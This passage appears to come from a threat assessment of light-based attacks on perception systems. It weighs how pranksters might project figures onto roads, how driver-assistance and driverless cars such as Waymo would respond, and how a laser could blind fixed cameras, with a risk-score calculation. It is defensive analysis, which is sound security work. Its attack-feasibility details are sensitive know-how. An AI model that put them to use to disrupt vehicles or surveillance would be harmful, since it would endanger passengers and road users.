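Pranksters are the other group to consider. They do not need secrecy or a reliable result, and the laser strikes suggest that the risk of prison does not deter all of them. They could project a figure onto a dark road.

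### Driver assistance, driverless cars and fixed cameras

In a car with driver assistance, the driver can overrule a false reading and may also see what caused it. An attack therefore depends on the driver not paying attention, or on the car reacting too suddenly for the driver to correct it.

A driverless car has no driver to overrule it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes a man punching the windows of a Waymo for six minutes with three passengers inside. Waymo's support staff told them to stay in the car, which drove off only when the man stepped far enough away. This caution makes a driverless car very easy to stop and leaves its passengers exposed. Making it hit something is harder, because the attacker would have to hide a real object from lidar and radar as well as from the cameras, which also record anyone who comes close.

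Fixed surveillance cameras change the rating most, because an attacker can measure the angles, practise and return on another night. If the laser's window of opportunity in the table changes from difficult to easy, the total falls from 31 to 22 and the rating rises from very low to low. The attack may also need less expertise, because the attacker does not have to track anything. But an intruder who only wants to avoid recognition can wear a mask, and one who wants to disable the camera can cover it or spray paint on the lens. Light is more useful to somebody who cannot get close to the camera, or who wants the guard to think that the camera is still working normally.
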